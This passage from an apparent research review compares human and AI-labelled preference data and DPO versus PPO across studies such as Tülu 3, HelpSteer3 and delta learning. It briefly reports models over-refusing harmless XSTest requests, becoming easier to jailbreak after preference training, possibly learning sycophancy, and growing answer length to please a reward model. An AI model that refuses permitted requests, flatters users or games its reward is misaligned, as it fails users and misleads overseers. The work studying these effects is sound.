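That score combines two tests. ToxiGen uses prompts designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups, and a classifier counts the toxic responses. XSTest mixes 200 unsafe requests with 250 harmless ones that look similar, and a model scores well by refusing only the unsafe ones. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. The volunteers may instead have voted against refusals, which would lower the XSTest score even if the assistant became no more hateful. The combined score is consistent with either explanation.

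HH-RLHF's labels also came from people, and the dataset raised the safety score slightly. In part of it, people compared answers for harmfulness, and the less harmful answer was treated as the chosen one, whereas Chatbot Arena volunteers voted for whichever answer they liked. Human preference data can therefore raise or lower safety, depending on what people judge and how developers use their judgments.

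Models trained on the Chatbot Arena votes did learn helpfulness. Those trained on the two Chatbot Arena sets scored 50.8 and 50.7 on instruction following, far above those trained on any other human-labeled set and close to the 52.8 for UltraFeedback, which has three times as many pairs as the 2023 Arena set. Averaged over the five categories other than safety, the 2023 set had the best result of any human-labeled set, at 52.2, compared with 51.1 for HH-RLHF, 49.8 for SFT alone and 54.8 for UltraFeedback. Anyone choosing by the overall average, which includes safety, would have rejected it.

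UltraFeedback added almost nothing to the safety score, which SFT had already raised from the base model's 32.7 to 91.8. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback picked the right answer in only 52.2% of RewardBench's safety comparisons, barely better than guessing. Adding HH-RLHF, HelpSteer and three other datasets raised that to 85.9%. But the assistant trained with this mixed-data reward model averaged 61.6 over all tests, slightly below the 62.2 with the UltraFeedback-only reward model.

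### Which part of UltraFeedback matters

UltraFeedback's lead could also come from its answers, since GPT-4 and other strong models wrote some of them. Ivison and colleagues tested this by building three subsets of 10,000 prompts, with answers only from the strongest, middling or weakest models in the pool. Assistants trained on these subsets averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. The weakest group included models such as Alpaca-7b, so the benefit apparently didn't depend on learning from GPT-4's answers, whereas in Sharma and colleagues' experiments it largely did.

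Ivison and colleagues conclude that the choice of which answer to prefer matters more than the quality of the answers. Their test doesn't fully support this, because GPT-4 labeled all three subsets. The gains over SFT were also only 0.5 to 1.3 points, so a difference between the subsets would be hard to detect.

The choice of prompts had clearer effects. ShareGPT prompts gave the best instruction following of any single source but lowered safety to 87.5, while FLAN prompts gave the best truthfulness. The full mixture had a higher average score than any single-source subset, though it was several times larger than most of them.

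### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) updated UltraFeedback's method. They generated answers with a pool of newer models, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. They then varied parts of the procedure, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1.

One ablation changed only the labeler. Five models scored the same answers to the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the team trained an assistant on each set of labels:

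| AI judge | Average score of the assistant |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 |

The whole range across judges is 0.7 points. When the team repeated SFT with different random seeds, the average varied by 0.3 points over five runs of the 8-billion-parameter model and by 2.6 points over three runs of the 70-billion-parameter model. Some of the differences between judges may therefore be due to chance. The team chose GPT-4o partly because it was cheap and convenient.

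This is good evidence that developers needn't worry much about which capable AI model labels their pairs. It doesn't show how AI labels compare with human ones, because the experiment had no human-labeled arm. The five judges came from only two companies and may well have shared biases that swapping one judge for another would not reveal.

Performance rose as Lambert and colleagues added pairs with new prompts, but not when they made more pairs from the same prompts. UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, which can form six pairs, so they could expand it from about 64,000 pairs to 383,000 without new prompts or answers. Training on the larger set gave no better results on average and slightly worse results on three tests. Prompts the model hadn't seen during SFT also worked slightly better than reused ones, though the best mixture contained both.

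The final mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model had 271,409 preference pairs. It outperformed UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on that model and by 3.3 points on the 70-billion-parameter model. The team suspected that UltraFeedback's answers came mostly from models weaker than their 70-billion-parameter model. If so, answer quality may matter more when training a strong model than it did for Tülu 2.

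### Regenerating a human dataset

Lambert and colleagues also took only the prompts from three existing preference datasets, HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and MultiPref, and ran them through their own pipeline. Each regenerated dataset produced a better assistant than the original.

HelpSteer2 is the most interesting of the three because its labels came from carefully managed human annotators. It would be easy to read the result as a win for AI labels over human ones, but regeneration replaced the answers too. A full test would need four runs, and the team did two of them:

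| | Human labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Original answers** | HelpSteer2 as released | No run |
| **New answers** | No run | Regenerated HelpSteer2 |

The top-right run would show the effect of changing only the labels, and the bottom-left run would show the effect of changing only the answers. Regeneration also changed how the pairs were formed, from two answers per prompt to the best of four answers paired with a random lower-ranked one.

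The UltraFeedback result makes it even less certain that replacing human labels improved HelpSteer2. GPT-4 had labeled the original UltraFeedback, so its improvement must have come from newer answers, a newer judge or some other change in the pipeline. The same changes probably account for at least part of HelpSteer2's improvement.

### An audit of individual pairs

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared the contents of five open datasets: Tülu 3's preference mixture, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer (apparently the second version), a mixed set called ORPO, and a set of coding pairs. Llama-3.3-70B rated the quality and difficulty of every prompt, and a separate reward model scored both answers in every pair.

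HelpSteer's prompts were worse than those in the other sets. The judge model rated 35% of them average or poorer, whereas it rated over 75% of the prompts in each of the other sets good or excellent. These ratings come from a single model, but poor prompts usually lack context or leave the request unclear, which makes it harder to judge which answer is better.

In the four general datasets, the reward model agreed with the label on only 70% to 80% of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues treat the rest as misaligned. Some of those labels are surely mistakes, but the reward model can also be wrong, and InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. The reward model's agreement with HelpSteer's human labels and with UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels fell in the same 70% to 80% range, so by this measure neither kind of labeler was clearly less reliable.

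The score gaps between paired answers in HelpSteer clustered around zero, so many pairs contained two about equally good answers. A model learns very little from such pairs, even when they are labeled correctly. The gaps in UltraFeedback were wider, as expected when the preferred answer is the best of four.

The team then trained eight SFT models on each dataset with DPO and averaged 14 benchmarks, none of which tested safety. The results for two of the models are typical:

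| Preference data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix | 56.0 | 62.1 |

HelpSteer did worse than UltraFeedback on all eight models. But the comparison favors the larger synthetic sets, because the team trained on each dataset at its full size and HelpSteer2 has only about 9,000 pairs.

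The last row, UltraMix, is a mixture that Djuhera and colleagues selected from all five datasets. They began with pairs that had good prompts and whose order matched the reward model's scores, then added more mathematics, coding and instruction-following examples. UltraMix has about 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than Tülu 3's mixture, and it did better on every model. Choosing among existing pairs, without new answers or labels, gained 2 points or more on these two models, close to the 3-point difference between HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback in the earlier study.

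### The case for expert labels

The human datasets in these comparisons were mostly old, small or made by crowd workers. Nvidia has continued to pay for human comparisons, collected much more carefully. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released 40,476 samples, over four times as many as HelpSteer2. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for software questions and fluency for questions in other languages. They could search the web but not use language models.

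Three to five annotators compared each pair on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction. The team kept the three judgments that agreed most and dropped samples where even those differed widely. The finished dataset has a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Filtering accounts for part of this agreement, so the figure overstates how closely two experts would agree on a new pair.

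To test the data, Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on different datasets. RM-Bench and JudgeBench measure how often a reward model prefers a correct answer to a flawed one:

| Training data | Labels from | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English parts | People | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | People | 82.4% | 69.4% |
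| HelpSteer3, all parts | People | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM-Preference | People and AI | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Preference | People and AI | 73.6% | 64.9% |

The datasets with only human labels did best, which suggests that careful human work is still useful even when AI labels are available. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, and the best results come from subsets of HelpSteer3 chosen after the fact. The full HelpSteer3 dataset is four times as large as HelpSteer2 but beat it by only 1.2 points on one test and 0.3 on the other.

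The instructions to annotators also affected the reward models. Annotators were asked to consider comments and style in code as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the coding part of the data scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding problems, where only correctness counts, while the model trained on all the English parts scored 66.7%.

Wang and colleagues then used the reward models for reinforcement learning on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. With the English reward model, its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. An older reward model built on HelpSteer2 raised it to 80.7, and the multilingual one raised it to only 69.8, despite having the best RM-Bench score. These are large gains from human comparisons on an already capable assistant, but the team didn't train a version with AI labels, which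 might have gained as much.

### AI judges trained on human comparisons

Nvidia's recent recipes use human annotations to train a judge model, which then does the labeling. Nemotron-4 340B, released in 2024, used roughly 20,000 human-annotated examples, and synthetic data made up most of the rest. That is very little human data for such a large model, but we can't tell from this how much worse the model would have been with none.

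For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about two answers and then score them. The training data came from HelpSteer3, a selection of votes from Chatbot Arena's operators, and synthetic safety pairs. The judge gives each answer a helpfulness score *h* from 1 to 5, plus a ranking *r* from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Its reward depends on how closely these match the values in the data, marked with asterisks:

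$$R = -\,|h_1 - h_1^*| \;-\; |h_2 - h_2^*| \;-\; |r - r^*| \;-\; 10\,F$$

*F* is 1 if the judge breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the two answers have scores of 4 and 2 in the data, and the ranking is 2. A judge that outputs scores of 4 and 3 and a ranking of 3 is off by one on both the second score and the ranking, so its reward is −2.

The trained judge then scores the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the assistant writes 16 answers, and the judge compares each answer with the next, and the last with the first. That takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. As in Skywork-Reward-V2, a limited set of human comparisons can thus guide any number of new judgments.

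HelpSteer3 excludes potentially unsafe tasks, so Nvidia added synthetic preference pairs for safety, which favor safe answers over harmful ones and helpful answers over needless refusals. This was a sensible precaution, since training on Chatbot Arena votes had lowered Tülu 2's safety score.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from the same base model and also used a judge of this kind for its RLHF stage. In one test, 160 steps of RLHF raised the assistant's score on ArenaHard v2, a newer version of Arena Hard, from 71.5 to 80.7 for hard prompts and from 40.6 to 71.2 for creative writing. On-policy distillation reached 85.5 and 71.0 in 52 steps. But one of its three teachers had gone through RLHF, so the student was still indirectly learning the judge's preferences.

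None of these results isolates the effect of the human labels. Wang and colleagues removed parts of HelpSteer3 only to compare reward models, and they never replaced the human labels with AI ones. The report on *Nemotron 3 Nano* includes no run without the human comparisons, and the test by Yang and colleagues compares two training methods. At the price Lambert gives, under a cent per comparison, an AI could relabel all of HelpSteer3 for about $400. Training a second reward model on those labels, and a second assistant with that reward model, would cost far more, but it would show how much the experts' labels had contributed.

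## Preference pairs built without any judge

Developers may not need even a cheap AI judge if they already know which of two models is better. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had two models answer each prompt and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. Nobody compared the answers, so the labels are wrong in the cases where the smaller model wrote the better one.

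The method is called delta learning, after the difference in quality between the two answers. The hypothesis is that training on this difference can improve a model that already writes better answers than both. SFT can't do that, because it pulls the model toward the answer it imitates. DPO makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so the model may keep moving in the direction from rejected to chosen and end up writing better answers than either.

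### Bold headings and other controlled tests

The clearest test used a kind of "quality" that anyone can count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in several ways and counted its headings afterward:

| Training | Headings in the training answers | Headings per answer afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 chosen, 2 rejected | 81.1 |
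| DPO, reversed | 2 chosen, 3 rejected | 1.1 |
| DPO, equal | 3 chosen, 3 rejected | 6.1 |

Reversed pairs nearly eliminated headings and equal pairs changed almost nothing, so the increase came from the direction of the difference, not from DPO in general. No training answer in the run that reached 81.1 had more than three headings, yet the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading, because the pairs taught it to add headings without teaching it when to stop.

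The team then tested the same idea on general quality. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the pairs instead lowered the score from 63.9 to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. Chance could explain some of these small differences, but their order fits the hypothesis.

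A pilot study had given a similar result. Geng and colleagues removed the UltraFeedback answers written by models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. DPO on the remaining pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score from 63.9 to 64.5, while SFT on the chosen answers cut it to 56.1. Most of that difference came from SFT making the model worse, since DPO gained only 0.6 points. The pilot is evidence that weak answers can be useful, but it doesn't test whether developers can do without a judge, because GPT-4 had scored the answers.

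### Matching Tülu 3 with two small models

The main experiment started from Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model and the prompts from its preference stage. For the original preference data, Lambert and colleagues used answers from much larger models and scores from GPT-4o, which Geng and colleagues estimate cost about $10,000. The new version took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from a smaller one, giving about 265,000 pairs.

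| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Average of Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original data | Several models | 63.0 |

The best small pair did about as well as the original data. About a third of its gain over SFT came from AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge's preferences affect the score, but the score on MATH, a set of competition problems with known answers, also rose from 31.2 to 42.6. The method also worked on another SFT model, OLMo 2 7B, raising its score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 using its original judged data.

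Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel the best pairs. This is an unusually clean ablation because only the labels changed. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of pairs, but using its labels did not improve the assistant's average score, which was 62.9, compared with 63.4 for size-based labels. GPT-4o's labels gave a better TruthfulQA score, 62.4 against 57.7, but a lower one on AlpacaEval 2. Geng and colleagues think the AlpacaEval 2 score was lower because GPT-4o's labels led to longer answers, which that test penalizes.

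Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models as sources of chosen and rejected answers. Gains grew with the gap in quality between the two models until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale scored by GPT-4o, then leveled off. Two pairings made the assistant worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model's answers were chosen, over those of either the 32- or the 14-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues suspect that these rejected answers were much better than what the assistant could write, so training taught it to avoid good behavior.

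The developer still has to know which model is better, usually from benchmarks. The small Qwen and Llama models had already been trained as assistants, so earlier preference training, including any human labels their developers used, may have shaped the difference between them.

### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. In their setup, the correct rule and each model are directions in a space with many dimensions, and a model is more accurate the closer its direction is to the correct one. Two teachers label every input, and the student trains to favor the more accurate teacher's label over the other's. They showed that, with enough dimensions and the right amount of training, most pairs of teachers that differ in accuracy will very probably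 improve the student, even if the student is already more accurate than both.

The reason is that the student moves, on average, along the difference between the teachers:

$$\text{average update} \;\propto\; \theta_c - \theta_r$$

Here θ*_c* is the better teacher's direction and θ*_r* is the worse one's, both scaled to length 1. Suppose the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. Their directions then have components of 0.59 and 0.31 along the correct rule. The difference, 0.28, is positive, so the student moves toward the correct rule.

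The teachers' errors remain after the subtraction, but they rarely reinforce the student's own errors, because unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. For a student that is 80% accurate, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of such teacher pairs to help. Training too long is still harmful because the student gradually picks up the teachers' errors as well.

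The theorem assumes that the teachers' errors point in random directions, which is doubtful for two language models from the same company. If both models have a flaw to the same degree, it cancels out. If the larger model has more of it, training reinforces the flaw along with the larger model's strengths. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, could spread this way.

### Olmo 3's preference stage

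In November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released the *Olmo 3* models, trained partly with delta learning. For the Think version, which reasons at length before answering, Qwen3-32B generated the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, on 200,000 prompts. The institute used this method partly because the usual judge-based method needs answers from many different models, and few open models published their reasoning.

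Qwen3-32B averaged 83.2 on ten benchmarks, well above the 70.3 of the Olmo model in training, and Qwen3-0.6B averaged 35.1, so these were not weak pairs in Geng and colleagues' sense. In the results described earlier, SFT lowered Olmo's average to 64.5, whereas DPO raised it to 72.9.

For the released 7-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the average from 70.1 to 72.7. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 74.1, compared with 71.9 without DPO, so the preference stage still added about two points to the final average. The gains were uneven. Scores rose from 67.8 to 75.1 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and from 57.6 to 62.7 on a 2025 mathematics competition. But the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, fell from 77.9 to 75.9.

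The IFEval result fits the hypothesis poorly. Olmo got worse at following this kind of instruction, even though the chosen answers came from Qwen3-32B, which scored 87.4 on the test, and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 62.3. Choosing the answers of the model that is better at a skill is evidently not always enough to improve that skill. Reinforcement learning later more than recovered the loss.

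The team still used LLM judges in parts of the training. For the Instruct version, which answers without long reasoning, they combined delta-learning pairs with pairs labeled by an LLM judge and found that each kind helped. During reinforcement learning, they also used an LLM judge to score answers to general chat prompts, which made up about a fifth of the Think model's prompts at that stage. They therefore still relied on a judge for open-ended conversation, where a program usually can't check the answer and human preferences seem most likely to matter.

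### Reversed labels that still helped

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on mathematical reasoning with Nvidia's Nemotron-8B. In one run, the chosen answer always came from a 7-billion-parameter model and the rejected answer from a 3-billion-parameter one. In another, both answers came from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and a checker chose the correct one over the incorrect one. DPO gave similar gains in both runs, so on these problems the method needed neither a judge nor a correctness check.

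A second experiment makes the reason less clear. The team took answers from a single model and paired them in all four combinations of right and wrong. Every combination raised the mathematics average, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, even the one in which the wrong answer was marked as better than the right one. But in Geng and colleagues' tests, such reversed pairs did harm.

One possible explanation is that a wrong final answer can follow mostly sound reasoning, so correctness is a poor measure of which answer is better. Another is that some of the gain comes from DPO on almost any reasoning pairs, however they are labeled. We can't separate the two explanations, because the experiment had no arm with random labels and the four results differ by only 1.1 points. Still, the results are a reason not to credit every gain after DPO to the labels.

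### Shortcuts in pairs from only two models

The most serious challenge came in October 2026. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that if the same two models write every pair, the student can learn to recognize the author instead of the better answer. Suppose the larger model uses bold text in a share *p_c* of its answers and the smaller one in a share *p_r*. Someone who guesses the label from bold text alone, tossing a coin when the answers match, will be right this often:

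$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If the shares are 80% and 30%, the guess is right 75% of the time. Adding prompts doesn't weaken this shortcut, because the same two models write all the answers.

The team found strong shortcuts in practice. In pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen answer was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in a dataset with many authors and an LLM judge. On GSM8K problems, a simple classifier using only formatting could tell the two models' answers apart well for one pair of models and perfectly for another.

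Curci and colleagues then kept the prompts from the judged dataset and replaced its answers. The table shows the average change over seven benchmarks, in points, after DPO:

| Model trained | Many authors, LLM judge | One pair of authors, no judge (mean of five pairs) | Nine authors, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
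| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Single pairs did much worse than the judged data on the first three models. Using nine authors recovered some of the difference, which fits the explanation. But the team ranked those nine by their scores on three benchmarks, which also made the order of the answers more reliable than ranking by size alone would have. The remaining difference could come from the judge or from the particular authors, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

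This is hard to reconcile with the tie with Tülu 3. Curci and colleagues trained mostly smaller models, on at most 128,000 pairs. Training on single pairs was also very sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. Some early runs used rates that suited the judged data but were too high for single pairs, though later runs with lower rates still fell short. The shortcuts also differ from one pair of models to another. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the student couldn't succeed just by writing more.

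Using more models to write the responses doesn't always help, either. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on preference pairs built from three families of small models. Pairs from the best single combination of two models raised its average on four reasoning benchmarks by 4.7 points, but training on all the pairs together did worse. The team gained 6.8 points only by training on each family's pairs separately and then merging the resulting changes to the model. Together, these studies suggest that delta learning can work as well as a judge but depends more on the choice of models and the training settings.

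In *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), DPO on Olmo 3's pairs at first left AMD's model less accurate than SFT had. This can be a misleading example of failure, because the same recipe caused no such loss in an ordinary model. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialized subnetworks, or experts. A balancing mechanism keeps all the experts in use, but the team had set it for earlier stages with much higher learning rates, and during DPO it changed the top-ranked expert for 54% of tokens.

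Turning the mechanism off reduced that to 5%, and DPO then raised the average from 71.6 to 72.7, so the pairs were usable. The IFEval score still fell, from 81.5 to 77.1. It had also fallen for Olmo 3, which makes it more likely that the pairs or DPO caused the loss, rather than one model's training.

### What model size can't supply

On these benchmarks, much of the gain from preference training seems to need only a fairly consistent difference in quality between the paired responses. That difference doesn't have to come from people, and no judge has to check each pair. This weakens the case for paying annotators to label ordinary mathematics, coding and knowledge questions, where a larger model usually gives better answers and people agree on what makes an answer better.

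None of these experiments had an arm with human labels, and their benchmarks could easily miss what such labels add. Of the 11 that Geng and colleagues used, ten compare the output with stored answers or check it with a program. The other, AlpacaEval 2, uses an LLM judge. People wrote many of the questions and answer keys, but nobody rated the finished assistants. Only AlpacaEval's judge might score a tactful reply to someone who has just lost a parent higher than a clumsy one.

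Size can also be a bad guide to quality. Geng and colleagues measured resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. Preference data from their best pair of models lowered Tülu's score from 90.1 to 74.7, while the original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. The larger Qwen model was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one, so always choosing its answers may have rewarded the wrong behavior. But the Llama pair also lowered the score, to 82.0, even though its larger model was more resistant, so this can't be the whole explanation. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts also contributed to the drop.

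People disagree about how blunt an assistant should be, or how much it should warn someone who asks about a risky hobby. Copying a larger model doesn't settle these questions, because being more capable doesn't make its answers right. Someone has to decide what the assistant should do, either by labeling pairs or by writing a rule.

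## How the training algorithm changes the comparison

Developers who switched from human to synthetic labels often changed the training algorithm as well. InstructGPT used human labels with PPO, while Tülu 3's preference stage used GPT-4o's labels with DPO. Comparing "RLHF" with "DPO on synthetic data" therefore mixes the effect of who labeled the pairs with the effect of how the assistant learned from the labels.

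### Fresh answers and fixed pairs

PPO scores new answers throughout training. If the assistant develops a bad habit, such as opening every answer with a compliment, PPO can correct it by giving those answers low scores. DPO trains on fixed pairs of answers, so it can't correct a habit that doesn't appear in them.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C. The dataset has one pair, in which A is preferred to B. DPO's loss depends only on how A and B compare, so it reaches its minimum once B's probability falls to zero, however the rest is split between A and C. A model that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time fits the data as well as one that always writes A. PPO can't produce that model, because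 the KL penalty for writing C would be infinite.

Real language models give every text some probability, so the example is extreme. But in a simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 11% to 23% even though that answer was missing from the preference pairs. A reward model can also overrate unfamiliar answers, but PPO limits the damage because its KL penalty applies to the answers the assistant writes.

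The two algorithms differ in other ways. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) treats several of these differences as separate choices, including whether to train a separate reward model, whether to use newly generated answers, and whether to compare more than two answers per prompt.

### The same pairs under both algorithms

Ivison and colleagues ran the most useful test in 2024. They trained Tülu 2 with DPO and with PPO on each of five preference datasets, using the same pairs to train PPO's reward model. PPO's average score was 0.7 points higher. It gained 2.3 points on safety and lost 2.5 on truthfulness. The table shows one human-labeled and one synthetic dataset, cut to the same size:

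| Preference data | Labels from | Algorithm | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People | DPO | 60.0 | 93.4 | 46.6 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | People | PPO | 58.0 | 92.8 | 47.0 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | DPO | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | PPO | 71.5 | 91.8 | 54.4 | 62.2 |

Switching from DPO to PPO raised the average by 0.1 points on HH-RLHF and 1.2 on UltraFeedback. Switching from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback raised it by 3.2 points under DPO and 4.3 under PPO. Someone who compared only PPO on HH-RLHF with DPO on UltraFeedback would find DPO ahead by 3.1 points and might conclude that it is the better algorithm, although PPO did at least as well on both datasets.

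The average safety gain is misleading because safety fell slightly on both of these datasets. Nearly all of the gain came from the 2023 Chatbot Arena votes, where the model scored 79.4 on safety with PPO and 67.3 with DPO. So the votes alone don't explain all of the drop in Tülu 2's safety score after training on them. Most of the truthfulness loss also came from one dataset, Nectar, where the model scored 8 points lower with PPO than with DPO.

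### Settings that decide whether training helps

Lambert and colleagues compared algorithms while developing Tülu 3, using UltraFeedback and an early SFT version of the 8-billion-parameter model. They included SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model, and length-normalized DPO, which divides each answer's log-probability ratio by the answer's length in tokens.

| Algorithm | Settings tried | Average score |
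|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| Standard DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Only two of the 11 runs beat SFT. If the team had stopped after standard DPO and PPO, they would have concluded that preference training on UltraFeedback didn't help. Cutting length-normalized DPO from three passes over the data to one, with every other listed setting unchanged, raised the score from 53.4 to 57.3.

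This is weak evidence that length-normalized DPO is better than PPO, since it was tried with six settings and PPO with two. It is much better evidence that one untuned run is a poor way to judge a dataset.

The settings can even reverse a comparison between datasets. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the team tried two mixtures of preference data at several learning rates. At 5 × 10⁻⁷, the first mixture scored 72.7 and the second 71.1. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, the first scored 71.2 and the second 74.4, so a team that used only the higher rate would have chosen the wrong mixture.

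### The 2024 case for PPO

Xu and colleagues reported much larger gaps between the algorithms. They trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and scored the results with a model released with the dataset. The SFT model gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. PPO raised that to 99.5%, and DPO only to 55.4%.

Most of that gap arose because the SFT model had learned from a different dataset, so the answers in the preference pairs were unlike its own. When Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on SafeRLHF's safe answers, DPO reached 71.8%. Removing pairs whose answers were both safe or both unsafe raised that to 95.8%. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the model writes new answers, a reward model labels them, and DPO runs again. This reached 99.7% in two rounds, but the assistant was still less helpful than the one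 trained with PPO.

The difference between PPO and DPO on HH-RLHF was modest. GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better on 42% of prompts and DPO's better on 30%, and it rated the rest as ties.

PPO also needed careful tuning. On introductory programming problems, the first PPO setup cut a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. After three changes, including much larger batches, PPO reached 44.4%, while iterative DPO reached 34.2%. Test programs determined which answers were correct, so none of these differences came from the source of the labels.

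### Answers that go out of date

If DPO's main weakness is that its pairs don't resemble the model's own answers, on-policy data should help. Lambert and colleagues tested this with prompts from Tülu 3's SFT stage. They built one set of pairs in which other models wrote both answers, and another in which the SFT model always wrote one of the two. Training that included the second set gave a better average score than training on the first set alone.

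*More is Less* (2025) reports a similar pattern for safety training with DPO. Models resisted attempts to draw out harmful answers best when they had written both answers in each pair and a reward model had ranked them. They did worst when the preferred answer always came from a stronger model. This fits the drop in jailbreak resistance that Geng and colleagues saw after training on pairs from two Qwen models, though they explained the drop differently.

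Even a model's own answers go out of date as it changes. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on users' requests and used the same reward model to score the answers in every run. The DPO runs differed mainly in how often the researchers replaced the model that wrote the answers with the latest version. They also tried GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples a group of answers to each prompt and favors those scoring above the group's average.

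| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (GPT-4 as judge) | Arena Hard score (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, writer never updated | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, updated every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, updated every step | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, updated every step | 75.2 | 54.3 |

With fresh answers, DPO did better than GRPO on one test and worse on the other, and both methods did far better than DPO with fixed answers. The choice between a DPO-style and a PPO-style loss therefore seems to matter less than whether the model trains on fresh answers. The pattern was the same on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, but the gaps were smaller. On one mathematics test, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with fixed answers and to 57–59% with fresher ones.

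The 30-point gap on AlpacaEval 2 probably overstates the improvement. Lanchantin and colleagues found that answers grew longer during training because the reward model scored longer answers higher, although AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length. Training only on users' requests with newly generated answers also lowered the mathematics score from 47.4% to 35.0%.

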